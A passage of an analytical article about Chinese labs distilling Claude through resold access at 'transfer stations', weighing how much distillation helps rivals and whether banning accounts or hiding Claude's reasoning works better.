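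Lambert doubts that DeepSeek's use of Claude in its reinforcement learning had much effect. He describes a very small number of samples, probably used to get an internal model started or to run a small experiment. His description fits the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure much better than the 12.1 million Anthropic counted in two weeks of July.

Access to Claude is also worth only as much as Claude's advantage over the next-best model to distil. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that no other model quite matched Opus 4.6 at long tasks with software tools, which made it unusually valuable to distil. He expected this advantage to fade within a few months, as it already had in mathematics, where developers now have plenty of models to learn from. A Chinese lab that lost access to Claude could therefore turn to a slightly weaker model, perhaps an open one that nobody can take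 away. Losing access would hurt the Chinese lab most just after an American lab had given its model a new ability.

For the same reason, Anthropic gains little by protecting Claude alone if OpenAI's or Google's models are nearly as good and easier to distil.

### Whether resale also holds rivals back

Resale may even hurt Chinese labs by taking their customers. CNA reported that the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China had spurred the growth of domestic models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. But the Chinese engineers WIRED interviewed preferred Claude for writing code, and someone who can get it cheaply through a transfer station has less reason to pay for Kimi or Qwen.

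The wholesaler described by the House Committee may take in as much as $52 million a year. If it closed, Chinese developers might win some of that business, which could be significant for a young company. They would also see more of their customers' real work. Several of them seem to value this highly, if Anthropic is right about why they forwarded requests to Claude.

The argument has limits. The money that programmers spend at transfer stations helps American labs only when the stations pay for their accounts. Programmers may also have to stop using Claude, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Beijing could restrict access to American models. And a station that keeps its customers using Claude instead of Chinese models may be selling their logs to the labs that make those models.

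Labs can partly avoid this choice by making distillation harder without shutting out ordinary users. Claude's hidden reasoning is very useful to a distiller but of little use to a programmer who needs a bug fixed, so protecting it hurts the distiller more. Banning a station's accounts hurts both, and some of the programmers will become customers of the companies Anthropic is trying to hold back.
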